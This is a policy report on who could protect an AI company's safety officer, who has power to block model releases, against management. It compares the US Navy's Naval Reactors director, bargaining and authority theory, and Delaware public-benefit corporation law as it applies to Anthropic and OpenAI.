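# Who could back an AI company's safety officer against its management

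## How the Navy and the Energy Department backed the director of Naval Reactors

An AI company's safety officer would be a named executive who could stop a training run or a model release on safety grounds. The weakness of this proposal is that the officer would work for the people whose plans the officer interrupts. A chief executive who wanted the release could overrule the officer, or replace one who would not give way. Whether a refusal lasts therefore depends on a backer, a body outside management that can keep the officer in post and enforce the officer's refusals.

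The US Navy has had an office like this for its reactors for decades, backed by the state with public money and the force of law. Most leading AI developers are not government-owned, so a safety officer there would have to seek backing from charters, trustees, regulators, insurers or customers instead. The naval arrangement is the standard for judging those substitutes, and much of it came about by accident.

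### What Naval Reactors does

Naval Reactors is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy. It is responsible for the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers, from research and design through operation to disposal, and for choosing and training the people who run them. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes a small headquarters that makes all the major technical decisions and keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. The program was operating 96 reactors by January 2024, when Admiral Bill Houston became its eighth director (Randall 2024, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*).

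The director can prevent a reactor from starting or have it shut down. The official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan 1990), has several examples from the tenure of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the program and ran it until 1982. When a shipyard had nearly finished a nuclear ship, Rickover's staff examined the crew, and nobody could start the reactor until he was satisfied with what the crew knew. At Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania run by a private utility, he stationed a representative who could shut down the plant and had no other job. In 1979 Rickover told a group of utility executives that the representative had used this power twice since 1957. One of them disliked the idea of an outsider whose action could affect the rest of the network, but an executive from the utility that ran Shippingport conceded that the arrangement had not been onerous.

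The director's job is much wider than the one proposed for AI companies. The director designs, buys and maintains the reactors as well as judging whether they are safe, so a director who refuses on safety grounds is still responsible for getting the ship to sea. A safety officer who could only block releases would have less to lose by refusing, and would probably know less about the system.

### Executive Order 12344, clause by clause

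The director's position rests on an executive order (a President's written instruction to the executive branch) that Ronald Reagan signed on 1 February 1982. The Reagan Library (1982) publishes the full text, which has ten short sections.

The first two create a unit in each department and put the same person in charge of both. That person must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or a naval officer.

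Section 3 provides most of the director's protection. The Secretary of the Navy (acting through the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Energy must each obtain the President's approval to appoint the director. The term is eight years, and the two Secretaries can end it early or extend it only "with mutual concurrence". A Navy Secretary who wants to remove a director over repeated refusals therefore has to persuade the Energy Secretary, who is not responsible for delivering ships. How well this protects the director depends on how independently the two Secretaries decide.

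The clause lists no grounds for removal, so if the two Secretaries agree, they need not prove misconduct or even give a reason. Requiring both to agree protects the director well against a single department that wants the director removed, but fairly poorly against the White House, because the President can dismiss either Secretary.

The length of the term matters because the director can remain in office after the people who made the appointment have left. Admiral Frank Caldwell, Houston's predecessor, served from August 2015 to January 2024 under three Presidents.

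Under section 4, a naval officer appointed as director is nominated for the grade of four-star admiral. Rank settles many arguments in a navy, and because this is the highest peacetime grade, an officer who holds it can expect little further promotion from the people he refuses. If the director is a civilian, the departments must specify the pay at the time of appointment.

Sections 5, 7 and 8 of the order set out the director's duties. In the Energy Department, the director supervises the two reactor laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, and is responsible for reactor safety, including "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations". In the Navy, the director supervises all technical aspects of nuclear propulsion and is also responsible for safety. The director's power to stop work follows from the power to enforce standards and from direct supervision of much of the work, though the order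 never uses the word "veto".

The remaining protection is the director's right to go directly to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. In the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer. In the Energy Department, the order put an Assistant Secretary between the director and the Secretary. Because of the right of direct access, neither official can keep the director's objections from reaching the Secretary.

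A President can normally revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, but in 1984 Congress provided that this order would stay in force "until changed by law", a provision now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. In 1999 Congress moved the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work into a new agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, and made the director one of its Deputy Administrators. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, the director reports to the Secretary of Energy through the head of the new agency but keeps direct access to the Secretary.

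### How one man's position became an office

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave research and development of atomic energy to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, while the Navy went on building ships, so a ship's reactor needed both agencies. Duncan credits "adroit maneuvering", the help of others and luck with getting Rickover assigned to both at once. He was chief of the Commission's Naval Reactors Branch and an assistant chief of the Bureau of Ships, the part of the Navy that designed and procured its vessels.

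Rickover's double post let him use the Commission's authority where the Navy had given him none. By the 1960s the fleet had grown too large for his own staff to examine every crew. Nuclear-trained fleet officers were the natural examiners, but Rickover, as an engineering officer, had no naval authority over officers at sea. As a Commission official, however, he was obliged to make sure that reactors had safe operators. William Wegner, one of his senior staff, used that mandate to set up examining boards of fleet officers. Rickover picked every member and received a copy of each report.

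Having two employers did not make his position secure, though. Navy selection boards twice declined to promote him from captain to rear admiral, and a captain passed over twice normally had to retire. TIME's *The Man in Tempo 3* reports that the second board turned him down despite pleas on his behalf from the Secretary of the Navy, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and his own superiors in the Bureau of Ships.

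In 1953 the Senate Armed Services Committee held up the promotion of 39 other captains until the Navy explained the Rickover case, as TIME reported that year. The new Navy Secretary, Robert Anderson, was reluctant to interfere with the promotion system, according to JTA's *Navy Retains Jewish Designer of Atomic Submarine*, and first arranged to keep Rickover in the service until another board could meet. He then announced a board with special instructions to choose one new rear admiral qualified in atomic propulsion machinery for ships, which left little doubt that it would choose Rickover.

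The heads of both agencies supported Rickover in 1952, but their support achieved nothing because the decision belonged to a board that was free to ignore them. The senators succeeded because they controlled 39 promotions that the Navy wanted. Edward Beach, a retired Navy captain who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, calls Congress "the real source" of Rickover's power and claims that outside pressure has never before or since overturned this way of ending a naval career.

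Rickover reached the mandatory retirement age in 1964 and stayed for the next eighteen years by successfully appealing to Presidents every two years, according to TIME's obituary, *Hyman George Rickover*. His formal status became so unusual that the normal selection procedures could no longer make him a full admiral. A congressional committee had to consider a special bill, H.R. 1717, whose record the Naval History and Heritage Command has kept.

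An arrangement like that ends as soon as somebody declines to renew it, and Rickover's ended despite his three decades of favour in Congress. TIME's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor* reported that in November 1981 Navy Secretary John Lehman, 39, recommended that Rickover, 81, retire. Within days the Pentagon announced that Reagan had decided to replace him, according to The Press' *Admiral retired* (1981). The last presidential waiver lapsed on 31 January 1982, as The New York Review of Books noted later that year.

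It is hard to call this simply a failure of the system. The Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role* gives the immediate causes as his feuds with contractors, his meddling in other Navy programs and his arbitrary treatment of officers. Beach, who admired him, writes that he had come to do as he pleased and took no account of his failing powers. An officer whom nobody can remove is also a hazard, so any scheme for protecting a safety officer needs a way to remove a bad one.

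Executive Order 12344 took effect the day after the waiver lapsed. Its stated purpose was to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices", and in most respects it wrote down what Rickover already had, including the two posts, the technical control and the access to both departments. The big change was in tenure. Rickover had kept his posts through favours that had to be renewed, while his successors would serve a fixed term that neither department could cut short on its own.

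### The roles that the state combined

The director's backing came from five roles held by different parts of the government. The division below follows from the order and Duncan's account of who owned and paid for what.

| Role | Who holds it | What it adds to the director's position |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The Navy and the Energy Department | They appoint the director, and neither can dismiss the director alone |
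| Owner | The Navy for the ships, the Energy Department for the laboratories | Contractors work on government property, to the director's standards |
| Customer | The Navy | It can refuse a ship that does not meet those standards |
| Funder | Congress, through both departments' budgets | It can pay for safety work and withhold money from a department that resists |
| Lawmaker | Congress, and the President by executive order | They can write the office into law and keep it there |

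The departments' responsibilities and funding overlapped. The Commission paid for the reactor plants of the first two nuclear submarines, and the Navy paid for those that followed. A contractor unhappy with Rickover's standards had few places to appeal, since the same government owned the laboratories, ordered the ships and paid for the work.

But the combination would have been much less useful if one official had held all five roles. In 1953 the Navy, Rickover's employer, was about to retire him, and lawmakers stopped it. The government had the power to enforce the director's decisions, and because that power was divided, one part of the government could protect him from another.

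### Why a Navy that wanted ships would back a strict safety authority

The Navy had many reasons to resent Naval Reactors, whose strict standards raised costs, added weight and delayed ships. In 1957 a chief of the Bureau of Ships proposed thinner radiation shielding to make the vessels lighter. Rickover kept to his decision that crews should receive no more radiation than civilian authorities allowed for civilian workers. Duncan thinks a laxer rule would have caused an outcry severe enough to endanger the whole propulsion program.

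An incident at Sasebo, Japan, in 1968 supports Duncan's judgement, which might otherwise be discounted because he worked for years in Rickover's office. On 6 May a Japanese monitoring boat picked up unusual readings near the submarine *Swordfish*, about a thousand times lower than the levels that international and American radiation bodies considered acceptable. American investigators concluded that the submarine had discharged no radioactivity, and nobody ever found a satisfactory explanation. The Japanese government, under political pressure, still suspended visits by nuclear ships until October. If a false alarm could keep nuclear ships out of a country's ports for five months, a real leak could have done far worse, and a warship that cannot enter allied harbours is much less useful. The Department of Energy now credits the program's environmental record for its ships being welcome in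 more than 150 ports.

So an accident would harm the Navy through the loss of crews, ships, access and public consent. Delay would harm it too, but less. Congress funded the fleet from year to year, and no customer could take its business elsewhere because a submarine was late. The Navy did have a reason to hurry, since the 1986 Los Angeles Times account put the Soviet navy ahead in most areas of nuclear-submarine technology, with faster and deeper-diving boats. But that kind of competition does not stop an organization from paying its staff. A company waiting for revenue from a blocked release is under more immediate pressure, and much of the harm from a bad release may fall on people outside the company.

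### Who can dismiss whom in an ordinary company

A company's shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, a small group that oversees the company and makes its biggest decisions. Each voting share usually carries one vote in these elections, though founders sometimes keep a class of shares with more. A company director is one member of the board, with a single vote, and has far less personal authority than the director of Naval Reactors. The board appoints a chief executive, who runs the business and, directly or through subordinates, hires nearly everyone else. Board members and senior executives owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own.

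Shareholders can vote board members out, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive can usually dismiss any other executive. The board could reinstate a safety officer whom the chief executive had suspended, and could also forbid the release, but the ordinary rules don't require it to do either. If the chief executive also controls most of the shareholder votes, board members would have to overrule the person they depend on for their seats.

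At an AI company, too, the five roles are split among different parties, most of them outside the company. The company employs the safety officer, but shareholders own it, customers buy from it, investors and lenders fund it, and legislatures make the laws it must follow. None of these outsiders ordinarily has a say in whether the officer stays. A chief executive can ordinarily remove a safety officer without anyone else's agreement, whereas the Navy Secretary needs the Secretary of Energy's agreement to remove the director of Naval Reactors early.

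## What a backer must be able to do for a safety officer

Suppose a safety officer blocks a model release due in two weeks, and the chief executive overrides the refusal and suspends the officer. A backer must be able to stop the release, because saving the officer's job alone would still let the model go out. It must also be able to save the job, or the next officer will know that refusing can end a career.

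Companies sometimes stop their own releases. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). But OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if management wanted to release the model. Two months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models still waiting for release.

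### How backing differs from advice, oversight and punishment

Backing is the power to keep the officer in post and enforce the officer's refusal while the model is still unreleased. This differs from the powers of an adviser, an overseer or a court. An adviser can tell the chief executive that the officer is right, but the chief executive can ignore the advice. An overseer can inspect the company's work and report on it, and a court can punish the company after the harm has happened.

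*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly does not count warnings, audits, published reports or recommendations as control, because none of these stops anything. Its test of an outside supervisor's independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension", which applies equally to an officer on the company's payroll.

Under OpenAI's safety guidelines of December 2023, an internal advisory group would send recommendations to executives, who would decide on releases, and the board could reverse their decisions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. The board's power to stop a release is closer to backing than the group's advice is, but it does not by itself protect the job of whoever objected.

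Anthropic has had an executive with a role similar to the proposed office. Under the policy reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. The paper could not determine whether the role was part of ordinary decision-making or an independent check on it. The right to approve decisions is a much weaker check if the person seeking approval can replace the officer.

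Punishment after the fact can still help, since a chief executive who expects a large fine may hesitate to override the officer. It works poorly when the harm is irreversible or when the company expects to earn more from the release than it would pay in fines, and it usually comes long after the officer has left.

### Six tests for a backer

No law or industry standard lists what a safety officer's backer needs. The six tests below are this report's own, drawn from the naval case and from the economics of authority and commitment.

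1. Appointment and removal: the backer has a say in choosing the officer, and management cannot dismiss the officer without its agreement.
2. Irrevocable power: management cannot cancel, rewrite or buy back the backer's powers.
3. Independent information: the backer can learn what the model does without relying on management's account.
4. Interest: the backer has a reason to support a refusal that costs the company money.
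5. Survival: the backer would keep its members, funds and powers through a fight with management.
6. Speed: the backer can act before the release.

The first two tests overlap, because a backer's control over dismissal does little for the officer if management controls the backer. A proposal in Lawfare to turn AI companies' safety teams into independent bodies inside the company draws on the example of American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Fed is funded by interest on government securities, so Congress cannot put pressure on it through the annual budget. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President can remove them only for cause. Naval Reactors has a different safeguard, since the two Secretaries can remove its head without cause, but only if they both agree.

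A backer must also be able to keep its power after opposing management, because it can win the first vote and still lose that power soon afterwards. OpenAI's board briefly ousted its chief executive in November 2023, and an overhaul of the board followed.

A backer must be able to act quickly, a requirement that is easy to overlook when drafting a charter. If a board meets every 90 days and a dispute starts at a random point in that cycle, 14 days before a release, the chance that a scheduled meeting falls before the release is 14/90, or about 16% (an illustrative figure, like all those in the worked examples below). The board would need a quick way to call an emergency meeting, or a standing delegate with the power to freeze the release.

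Doing well on one test cannot make up for failing another. If a backer needs a month to assemble excellent information, the model will already be public by the time the backer has it.

### Formal and real authority

A backer may hold every legal right it needs and still have almost no control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with a model of a superior and a subordinate. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often belongs to whoever knows more.

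In the model, the subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one. The superior can investigate too, but this takes time and effort. If she learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate wants. Otherwise she accepts the recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse, and the subordinate controls the decision without having any right to make it.

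Here the backer takes the superior's place and management takes the subordinate's. If the backer is independently informed in 20% of disputes, it can overrule management on its own knowledge only in those, and has to rely on somebody else's account in the other 80%. It will actually do so in fewer than 20%, because an informed backer will sometimes conclude that management was right. If that happens half the time, the backer overrules management on its own knowledge in 10% of disputes.

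Several of Aghion and Tirole's other results make matters worse for a safety officer. A superior who supervises too many activities has less time to learn about each. A superior facing an urgent decision investigates less and is more likely to approve what the subordinate proposes, so a two-week deadline favours management. When their aims differ enough, the subordinate does better by withholding information, because an informed superior might overrule him. Management would therefore have most reason to withhold information in the disputes where the backer most needs it.

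The safety officer is well informed and disagrees with management, so can close some of this gap. But suspension would normally cut off the officer's access to the model, and what the officer remembers becomes less useful as engineers keep changing it. The backer therefore needs a source of information that the chief executive cannot cut off at the same time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes outside evaluators who work continuously inside a developer, with sufficient access, independence and some accountability for how the developer responds to their findings. Evaluators already working there when the dispute began would be far more useful than a team that still had to negotiate access.

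There is also a way for an ignorant backer to keep some control, and it depends on an assumption in the model. The superior's expected benefit, before the cost of investigating, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where E is the chance that she learns the facts, e is the chance that the subordinate does, B is what her preferred project is worth to her, and α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's choice. Aghion and Tirole take α to be positive, so an uninformed superior gains on average by saying yes. A dangerous release could make α negative, and then saying yes is worse than doing nothing.

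They note in a footnote that if one of the possible projects would do harm, even an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules it out. The default for releases therefore matters a great deal. The backer's ignorance helps management if a release goes ahead unless the backer objects, but management has to supply the evidence if the backer must agree first.

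### When management would believe the backer

A backer that blocks releases until it sees evidence must be willing to accept the consequences of the delay. If the chief executive doubts that the backer is willing, he can wait for it to give in.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examines threats that the person making them would not want to carry out when the time came. Such a threat fails unless that person can show that he would have an incentive to carry it out. In the refused-release case, management will believe the backer only if the backer would be worse off yielding than carrying out the threat.

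Suppose the backer owns shares in the company and threatens to block a release if management overrides the safety officer. Blocking the release would cost the backer $50 million, and letting the override stand would do $20 million of damage to its reputation. A chief executive who knows those figures can expect the backer to yield. If the backer had signed a contract to pay a third party $40 million whenever it let an override stand, yielding would cost it $60 million and the threat would become believable.

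Schelling's example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept the lower offer or lose the sale. But Schelling points out that the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet. A penalty clause that management can buy out would fail the same way.

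Another of his devices is to hand the threat to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the further consequences. A good backer would be much like this agent. He also borrows Walter Lippmann's comparison with a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar. A rule that the chief executive must publish every override would discourage overrides in the same way, without giving anyone the power to prevent them.

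Management could promise to respect the officer's refusals and build a reputation for doing so, but reputation might not be enough to make it keep the promise. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines a similar promise by the English Crown to repay its debts. Kings had a reason to repay because they would want to borrow again, but when a war threatened their survival, they cared less about future loans. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. He paid the interest but refused to return the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628.

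After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled new taxes and could audit the Crown's spending. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will, since removing one required a criminal conviction or the action of both houses of Parliament. Two earlier kings had lost their thrones, so the threat of removing another was believable. Parliament also gave the new king enough revenue to fight France, which gave him a reason to keep to the bargain. North and Weingast call this arrangement self-enforcing because the main parties want to abide by it after making it.

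Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s. Economic historians have disputed how much of this the revolution caused, partly because rates did not fall immediately. The argument about incentives is stronger than the evidence on timing. Management is most likely to break a promise to respect a safety officer's refusals when the company seems to need a release to survive, and it will look for a way out of a scheme that gives it nothing in return.

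### What a second body's consent is worth

Under mutual concurrence, the rule that protects the director of Naval Reactors, nobody can remove the officer early unless two separate bodies agree. How well this protects the officer depends on how separate the two bodies are.

Suppose each of two bodies would agree to dismiss the officer in 30% of disputes. If they judge independently, the chance that both agree is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. More generally, if each body agrees with probability p and their decisions have correlation ρ, the chance that both agree is p² + ρp(1 − p).

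| How the two bodies decide | Correlation | Disputes in which both agree to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 9% |
| With substantial overlap | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| As the same people | 1 | 30% |

If the same people sit on both bodies, the second vote adds paperwork but no protection. Even two bodies with no members in common will tend to reach the same answer if the chief executive briefs both of them or both depend on the same investors. Independent information helps each body judge well and makes the two less likely to make the same mistakes.

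The rule also makes it harder to remove a bad officer, but by much less. If each of two independent bodies would agree to dismiss an incompetent officer in 90% of cases, both would agree in 81%. Dismissals for incompetence therefore fall by only 10%, compared with 70% for dismissals in ordinary disputes, provided that the bodies can tell the two situations apart.

Mutual concurrence applies only to dismissing the officer. Extending it to the officer's refusal of a release would do harm, because both bodies would have to agree before the release stopped. If each body independently upheld a refusal in 70% of disputes, together they would stop the release in only 49%. A safety officer should want either body to be able to stop a release on its own, while dismissal still requires both.

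### The first day, month and year of a refused release

On the first day, the backer has to freeze the situation, even if it doesn't yet know who is right. The release stays blocked, the officer stays on the payroll with access to the model and the test records, and nobody deletes anything. The freeze should take effect on written notice, because two weeks of negotiation over whether a freeze exists would let management release the model.

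By the end of the first month, the release date has passed, customers may be waiting and a rival may have a product on the market. The backer should have the officer's reasons, management's reply and a technical opinion of its own. It then has to decide whether to keep the model back, allow the release with conditions or let it go ahead. Separately, it has to decide whether to reinstate the officer or agree to a dismissal, because an officer who was wrong about the model may still deserve to keep the job. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a decision by how people made it, including whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing.

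A management that lost the argument can quietly reverse the outcome during the first year afterward. The chief executive could cut the officer's staff, move the safety tests to another department or let the officer's contract run out. Owners sympathetic to management might replace the backer's members or amend the document that gives them their powers. So the backer needs some control over the officer's budget and the choice of successor, and its own seats and money must be out of management's reach. One sign of success would be management changing its plans when the officer objects, without another confrontation. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise think that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops.

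### Whether only a state could pass all six tests

There is a serious argument that only a sovereign backer, one that is part of the state, could protect a safety officer at a private lab. A private lab here is any developer that no government owns, even if its shares are publicly traded. OpenAI itself has written that decisions about how society manages the risks of frontier AI should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". The argument needs seven premises, one for each test and one about private backers acting together, and each is open to challenge.

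A backer must first have some control over the officer's job. A company can give an outsider that control by contract, even if no law requires it, and courts will enforce the contract. The officer's main difficulty is getting management to sign one before it has a reason to object.

A backer must also offer protection that lasts. Owners can amend a charter or renegotiate a contract, but a statute binds them without their consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this: "A contract is how it starts. A law is how it lasts." But the history they recount shows that private arrangements can have force. Before the Federal Reserve, New York banks submitted to inspection by their own clearing house, which could suspend or expel any that did badly. A state's promises aren't permanent either, as James I's lenders found out, because a government can repeal its own laws and no higher authority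 can make it keep its word.

A state could get more information than a private body because it can compel a company to hand it over. In practice, the American government has also relied on requests. Its 2026 framework asks participating developers to make certain models available for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Private agreements may provide more access. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, though those evaluators would have no power to stop a release.

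The argument also assumes that only a state has enough reason to back a costly refusal. The public bears much of the harm from a dangerous model, while investors and many customers want the release. But officials also want economic growth and a lead over China. President Trump has called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", CBS News reported. Even a regulator that sees the danger may hold back. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it had not used the strongest ones when the bank collapsed in 2023.

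The state seems far more likely to survive than other backers, since no company can bankrupt or replace a government. But the safety officer would depend on a particular agency, whose head and budget are much easier to attack. Rickover needed senators to rescue him from the Navy. A private body might also draw on the state's power. Lawfare describes a series of 2026 proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator under federal supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

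Governments can act fast enough. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* recounts how the US administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and how OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of American companies at the government's request. It also complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Such speed does little to help a safety officer, because a government acting on its own fears might block a model that the officer had cleared or ignore one that the officer had refused.

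Finally, the argument holds only if private backers would fail the tests together as well as separately. The tests do not require one body to pass them all, and even the director of Naval Reactors relies on several bodies. For instance, trustees might control the officer's removal, while outside evaluators supply the information and an insurer has the financial reason to resist. But Aghion and Tirole warn that a subordinate with several superiors can sometimes play them off against each other, and a chief executive would have two weeks to try. The private backers would also need a court that could enforce their agreement before the release date, so they would still depend partly on the state.

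## Public-benefit charters

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The purpose appears in the certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document a company files with the state. Courts can enforce a charter, but the law offers very little backing to a safety officer whom the chief executive has suspended. It is more useful to directors who already want to take the officer's side.

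### The duty to balance

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which created the PBC in 2013 and sets out the rules in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. This can be almost any positive effect, or reduction in a harmful effect, on people or communities other than the shareholders. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). This wording could support either side in a dispute over a release, since the safety officer could cite "responsibly" and the chief executive could cite "develop".

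Under section 365, the board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The section sets no weights, so a board could claim to have balanced these interests whether it gave safety nine-tenths of the weight or one-tenth.

Directors also get a safe harbour. A balancing decision satisfies their legal duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A director with $50 million of stock could vote for a release likely to add $1 million to the value of that stock and still count as disinterested, unless the holding would create a conflict at an ordinary company.

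Nothing in these sections restricts a chief executive's power to dismiss a safety officer.

### Who can sue

Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but people have no right to enforce it merely because they are meant to benefit. Under section 365, a company's public-benefit provisions create no duty to people who have an interest in the benefit. Section 367 limits suits over the balancing duty to shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. If the company trades on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

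Going public therefore greatly lowers the stake a shareholder needs to sue Anthropic. Estimates before the offering valued the company at as much as $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and 2% of that would be $40 billion. A $2 million stake is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A senior employee paid partly in stock might own that many, so a suspended safety officer could perhaps sue as a shareholder.

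OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the 2% rule applies. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, owns 26% and Microsoft 27%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. At that valuation, 2% of the company would be worth about $15 billion. Few shareholders could reach that threshold, and those who bought their shares for the financial return would have little reason to sue over safety.

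Shareholders would also need to know what had happened. A PBC must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but its board chooses the objectives and how to measure them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### How little a court would review

The first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors came on 29 July 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). It concerned MPower Financing, a company that lends to international students and was short of cash in early 2025. Two funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered new financing under a deal that would let them convert about $109 million of debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 financing round. Full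 conversion would raise their stake from roughly 25% to 85%.

Holders of more than half the stock objected to the deal and demanded a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyer also recommended. A board committee approved the deal without a vote. Holders of roughly 30% of the stock then sued, and the judge dismissed the case under the safe harbour.

Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had to plead facts suggesting that the committee had failed one of the conditions. The judge treated the "sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, which plaintiffs can show only if the company received nothing for what it gave up. A model release that brings in revenue would easily satisfy the condition, even if the safety officer's objections were valid.

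The requirement to be informed is more promising. If the directors had never seen the officer's objection, a shareholder could argue that they did not know what they were balancing. The officer should therefore send a written warning to every director. But directors who read the warning and approved the release anyway could cite it as proof that they understood the risk.

A better-prepared case might get further. The MPower plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence. They also sued without first using their right to inspect the company's records. The judge left open whether courts should review a sale of control more strictly. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a corporate law firm, warned that choosing the PBC form is "not a free pass" and advised directors to keep a clear record of the interests they considered. Still, a release decision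 is much more like everyday business than a sale of control is, so a judge would probably examine it less closely.

### Permission without obligation

A PBC charter mainly helps a board that wants to refuse a release. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as this benefits shareholders financially. They can often justify a refusal on those grounds, since a disastrous release could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. A PBC board can stop a release even when it expects this to leave shareholders permanently worse off, and the safe harbour protects that decision as well.

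The difference between a public benefit corporation (PBC) and an ordinary company is clearest when somebody offers to buy it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried in November 2026. He said Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. A PBC board could accept such a bid or turn it down, for instance because the buyer meant to release a model that the safety officer had blocked.

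*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, similarly says that the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue profit and the public benefit together. The statute uses the word "shall", which makes balancing compulsory, but this only obliges the board to weigh the officer's case. A board that does so and then sides with the chief executive has complied.

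Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the board may not resolve conflicts between the three interests in the shareholders' favour, CNA reports. This makes a refusal a little easier, because investors who bought shares after that warning would have a weaker complaint if a blocked release cost them money. But Anthropic also tells investors "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as the Los Angeles Times quotes it, so the company has left itself free to put either the shareholders or its purpose second.

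In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also points to the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Directors who believed that claim could sincerely argue that overriding the safety officer served the company's purpose.

Critics say the charter's purpose is too loose to prevent this. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced they are doing good that they fail to ask the right questions. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. A charter that banned the release of any model that failed a named safety test would give the officer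 something firmer to rely on. But such a rule would go out of date quickly, and charters are hard to revise, which is a fair reason to keep the purpose broad.

### How a company can drop the status

A company can drop its public-benefit status fairly easily. Delaware once required a supermajority of shareholders to approve the change, but Gibson Dunn notes that it repealed that rule in 2020. The change now follows the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, in which the board proposes it and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

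Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so under the ordinary procedure they could supply the shareholder majority for a charter change on their own. The board would have to propose the change first, and directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, might refuse. OpenAI's Foundation must approve any change to the article that states the mission, and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the mission.

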